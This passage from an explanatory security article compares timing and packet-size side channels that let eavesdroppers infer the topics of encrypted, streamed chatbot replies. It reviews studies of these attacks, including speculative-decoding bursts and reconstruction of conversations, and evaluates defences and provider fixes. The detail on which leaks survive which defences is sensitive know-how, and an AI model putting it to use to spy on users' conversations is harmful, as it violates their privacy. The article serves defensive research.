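Other researchers have since measured timing and packet size separately. In most of their tests, packet size leaked much more information, though attacks using timing alone usually still did better than guessing. Their work also shows which defences protect against which leak; several common ones hide packet sizes but barely change timing.

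### Timing compared with packet size

Timing was least effective in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. Researchers at the University of Toronto ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a cloud server and captured its encrypted traffic to a client more than 1,500 miles away. The model used EAGLE, a form of speculative decoding that drafts tokens from the target model's internal features. After training on 30 replies to each of the 50 medical questions, their classifier identified the right question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% from the delays between packets, compared with 2% for guessing. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes the wording more random, accuracy from timing fell to 4.8%.

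The researchers then simulated a busy server by randomly varying the time per decoding cycle. The timing attack's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 6.4%, while the packet-size attack's accuracy stayed at exactly 77.6%, which suggests that the simulation changed only the delays. The classifier was trained on data from a quiet server, so an attacker who recorded training data from an equally busy server might do better than 6.4%. The packet-size attack also depended a little on timing, because it merged packets that arrived within 55 ms of each other.

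These results look far worse than the 94.7% that Carlini and Nasr achieved on GPT-3.5, but they had to tell apart only two prompts. Suppose a classifier gives every candidate prompt a score with normally distributed noise, and the true prompt scores higher on average by d standard deviations. With two candidates, it is right with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50, the true prompt has to beat 49 others:

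P(correct out of 50) = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^49 dx

Here φ is the normal density. In this model, 94.7% accuracy with two candidates corresponds to about 52% with 50, and 14.4% accuracy with 50 candidates corresponds to about 78% with two.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the remaining gap, because answers to two medical questions are likely to be more alike than the two lists of numbers. The Toronto researchers were also testing their own reimplementation of a rival method. They changed the server to send each token in its own packet, as ChatGPT did, and trained on 30 recordings per prompt, while Carlini and Nasr used 250 for the OpenAI models. They attribute the low score to network noise, but they report no timing test from close to the server, so it is hard to tell whether noise or a weak signal was the cause.

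Microsoft tested commercial services over the internet, trying to pick out questions about money laundering from unrelated ones. One of its classifiers was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. Across 28 models, its mean area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was about 71% using timing and 89% using packet sizes. Microsoft reports averages of 71.8% and 97.1%, but those figures are close to the medians. Random guessing would score a little under 50%, roughly the share of target questions in the data.

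For Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100% from packet sizes and 64.3% from timing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored higher from timing (82.4%) than from sizes (76.3%), and for Claude 3 Haiku the two scores were almost equal at 80%. Google and Anthropic put several tokens into each packet, about 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6 for Haiku, which makes the lengths of individual tokens harder to infer. Timing is therefore more useful to an eavesdropper when sizes are less informative. However, the timing-only classifier also had access to the number of packets in each reply, so part of its score may come from reply length, which Carlini and Nasr had deliberately excluded.

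Pouryousef and colleagues sorted unseen prompts into six categories with 55.4% accuracy from timing alone, but they do not say whether their servers used speculative decoding. They ran the models on their own hardware and recorded traffic at the client, so there was probably little network noise. Their classifiers most often confused coding with mathematics, the two categories with the closest average delays. If the servers generated one token at a time, some of this leak must have other causes, such as how the server divides text into messages. Switching off speculative decoding might then reduce the timing leak without removing it.

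Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, examined the bursts more directly by counting how many tokens arrived together from DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, which produces the same kind of bursts as speculative decoding. The chatbot sent each token in its own packet, so arrival times alone revealed the groups. The counts identified the topic 73.3% of the time among ten medical topics and 54.5% of the time among ten legal ones, compared with about 10% for guessing.

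The same counts were useless against GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, with 11.0% and 10.1% accuracy. About 98% of the API's packets held exactly two tokens, so there was almost no burst pattern. The delays between packets could still carry information, and Microsoft's timing-only classifiers scored 73% to 79% on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini that year.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated network problems by deleting and reordering packets, this time with token lengths included in the attack. Doing both to 10% of packets barely changed accuracy on medical topics for DeepSeek's chatbot, but reduced it from 92% to 16% for a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Neither change lengthens the gaps between packets, so the test gives little evidence about jitter.

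### Sending tokens at a fixed rate

The most direct defence against a timing attack is to send tokens on a schedule that doesn't depend on when the model produces them. Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a fixed rate r, one exactly every 1/r seconds. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest. Network jitter still varies the arrival times, but not in a way that depends on the content.

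Carlini and Nasr used GPT-4o's packet delays in different languages to estimate the overhead of a defence that sends messages at fixed intervals. Sending a message every 10 ms adds almost no delay but increases bandwidth use by 50% to 300%, because many of the messages are empty. Sending one every 80 ms increases bandwidth use by less than 10% and delays each token by 4 to 13 ms. They write that the defence would stop their attacks completely, but they did not run the attacks again with it in place.

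These figures are hard to reconcile. If empty messages are as large as real ones, an overhead of 50% to 300% on a 10 ms schedule means that real packets came every 15 to 40 ms on average. On an 80 ms schedule, such a stream would fall behind, and each token would lengthen the reply by 40 to 65 ms instead of 4 to 13 ms. The figures could be consistent if the empty messages were smaller than real ones, but an eavesdropper could then recognise them by size and recover much of the original timing.

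A server that sends messages on a fixed schedule must also pad them, so that every message, real or empty, has the same size. Even then, the eavesdropper can see when the stream ends and so can tell a one-line answer from a long essay. To hide this, the server would have to keep sending empty messages after the reply is complete, for example until the total reaches one of a few standard lengths.

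The loss of speed is a bigger problem for a fast model. Sending one token every 80 ms delivers 12.5 tokens per second, so a 500-token reply takes 40 seconds, even if the model could write it in five. The provider also has to choose one rate for both easy and hard text. In the earlier illustration, speculative decoding produced easy text at 16 ms per token and hard text at 38 ms. A 16 ms schedule would leave 58% of the messages empty on hard text, while a 38 ms schedule would make easy replies take more than twice as long and lose most of the speed-up. A server could avoid some of this if, every 80 ms, it sent all the tokens that were ready in a packet padded to a fixed size. The text would appear in small chunks, but fast replies would stay fast.

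Random delays, an alternative to a schedule, have to be large to work. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) studied a different leak, in which response times reveal whether another customer has recently sent the same text. To reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the average random delay had to be 9 to 16 times as long as the time difference it was hiding. That ratio may not apply to streamed replies, but an eavesdropper on a streamed reply sees hundreds of delays and can average out much of the noise, so small random delays are unlikely to be enough.

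### Padding, batching and extra packets

The other defences change the packets. Random padding adds a varying number of bytes to each, and fixed-size padding makes them all the same size. Token batching puts several tokens into each packet, so an eavesdropper gets fewer and coarser measurements. Packet injection adds fake packets to the stream at random times.

Microsoft tested the first three defences in the table below on GPT-4o mini, which it chose because the model was highly vulnerable and hard to protect. The remaining rows come from *When Speculation Spills Secrets* and show how often an attack based on packet sizes picked the right question out of 50. Lookahead decoding and retrieval are two ways of drafting tokens.

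| Defence | System attacked | Measure | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | AUPRC | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini | AUPRC | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini | AUPRC | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Lookahead decoding | Accuracy | 65.6% | 3.6% | 5.1 times the text bytes |
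| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Retrieval | Accuracy | 100% | 27.2% | 8.2 times the text bytes |
| Padding to 1,024 bytes | Lookahead decoding | Accuracy | 65.6% | 3.2% | About 230 times the text bytes |
| Combining 20 cycles per packet | Lookahead decoding | Accuracy | 65% | 9.2% | Longer pauses |

Random padding looks much stronger in the Toronto tests than in Microsoft's. One reason is that Microsoft's classifier also used timing, which padding does not change. Another is that random padding averages out when the attacker needs only a general property of the reply. Padding of 0 to 48 bytes has a standard deviation of about 14 bytes, roughly three times the length of a typical English token. Over 400 packets, the error in the average falls to 0.7 bytes (14/√400). An eavesdropper could still estimate the average token length quite well, even though the padding would hide the length of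 any single token.

Fixed-size padding does not have this weakness, and it increases traffic by less than the factor of 230, which counts only the bytes of text, about 4.5 per packet on average. If each packet also carries 150 bytes of formatting, as Anthropic's did in 2024, padding makes the whole packet about eight times as large. A reply of 500 packets would then take up a little over half a megabyte, about the size of a photograph on a web page.

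How well padding protects speculative decoding depends on how the server groups tokens into packets. If it sends all the tokens from one cycle in a single packet, the packets leave at nearly regular intervals, so only their size reveals how many tokens were accepted, and padding them to a fixed size hides this. If it sends each token separately, the accepted tokens appear as a burst of packets, which padding doesn't hide.

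Two other results show how much information can remain after padding. Zhang and colleagues found that padding reduced their attack to what token counts alone could reveal. That was close to chance for GPT-4o but about 73% on medical topics for DeepSeek's chatbot. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded traffic from groups of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. After removing every feature based on packet size or data volume, they could still identify the task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The remaining features included the order and direction of traffic as well as its timing.

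Batching gave mixed results. In Microsoft's simulations, grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models, with GPT-4o mini the main exception. But the attack still reached an AUPRC of 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent an average of 4.4 tokens per packet. It reached 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent much larger groups. Microsoft's simulated groups all held the same number of tokens, whereas a real server's groups may vary in size and timing with the content.

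Packet injection is meant to disguise both timing and size, but it did little to disguise timing. Across eight models, Microsoft's timing-only scores fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and two barely changed. Zhang and colleagues simulated a similar defence by inserting copies of real packets. Adding 20% more packets usually made little difference. Doubling the number of packets reduced the attack's accuracy to between 12% and 39%, so even that much extra traffic gave incomplete protection.

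A defence that leaves the attack with an AUPRC above 90% may still protect users, because that score comes from a test in which nearly half the questions were on the target topic. In Microsoft's main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Azure before any fix. When Microsoft projected this result to traffic where the topic is rare, an attacker who wanted to find 10% of the target questions would have had a precision of only 2.3%. Padding that lowers the score to about 93% could therefore make mass surveillance impractical, but it would give less protection against someone who already suspects a particular user and has only a few topics in mind.

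### What providers have done

Providers first introduced defences against a simpler attack. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky worked out the length of each token from the size of its packet, then used a language model to guess sentences that fitted those lengths. They reconstructed around 27% of the replies. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, responded in March 2024 by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. Carlini and Nasr note that their own attack still worked after services had fixed this leak, as expected, since it relies on timing.

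Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about the timing attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April, but their paper does not describe any changes either company made in response. Microsoft later found that timing still leaked some information from OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2025, although by then the companies were serving newer models.

Microsoft began notifying providers of its own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each streamed response, in a field called "obfuscation". Microsoft copied this approach on Azure, and Mistral added a parameter called "p" with a similar effect. Microsoft judged that the Azure fix had reduced the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

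The three fixes Microsoft describes all add random padding. None of them makes a server send tokens at regular intervals, so they do not address the timing leak that Carlini and Nasr reported. They may still hinder some timing attacks indirectly. For example, the attack on Claude 3 Opus needed packet sizes to count tokens, and enough padding would make that count unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed dozens of applications in 2025 and sorted them into seven types of deployment. The only type that used both batching and padding was chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host themselves. The same companies' APIs relied on batching, and DeepSeek's chatbot had no effective defence. Zhang and colleagues name Cloudflare as the only provider that claimed to pad its API traffic, so they seem to have missed OpenAI's change in August.

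A provider's defence can also disappear before the reply reaches the user. Many companies build chatbots on another company's API, and common software for doing this unpacks the protected stream and forwards the text one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues built such a chatbot on GPT-4o. Eavesdropping revealed the medical topic 73% of the time on the API and 92% of the time on the chatbot. The application's developer would have to add padding again on the final connection.

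Carlini and Nasr also tried to recover whole conversations from this kind of traffic. Their system finds recorded conversations with similar traffic, has a language model write text that fits the observed token lengths, and then refines its guesses by sending them to the real service. They report success in about 95% of cases, counting recovered text as a success if it is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts followed a template, and the examples retrieved at the start already had a similarity of 0.94, which the full attack raised to 0.96 at best. The attack did much better on some replies, raising character-level similarity from 0.32 to 0.85. Token lengths contributed heavily to that result, so it supports padding as a defence more than it shows how much timing reveals.

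Users can avoid most of the problem by turning off streaming where a service allows it, as Microsoft recommends. The reply then arrives all at once, so an eavesdropper learns only its total size and how long the user waited.
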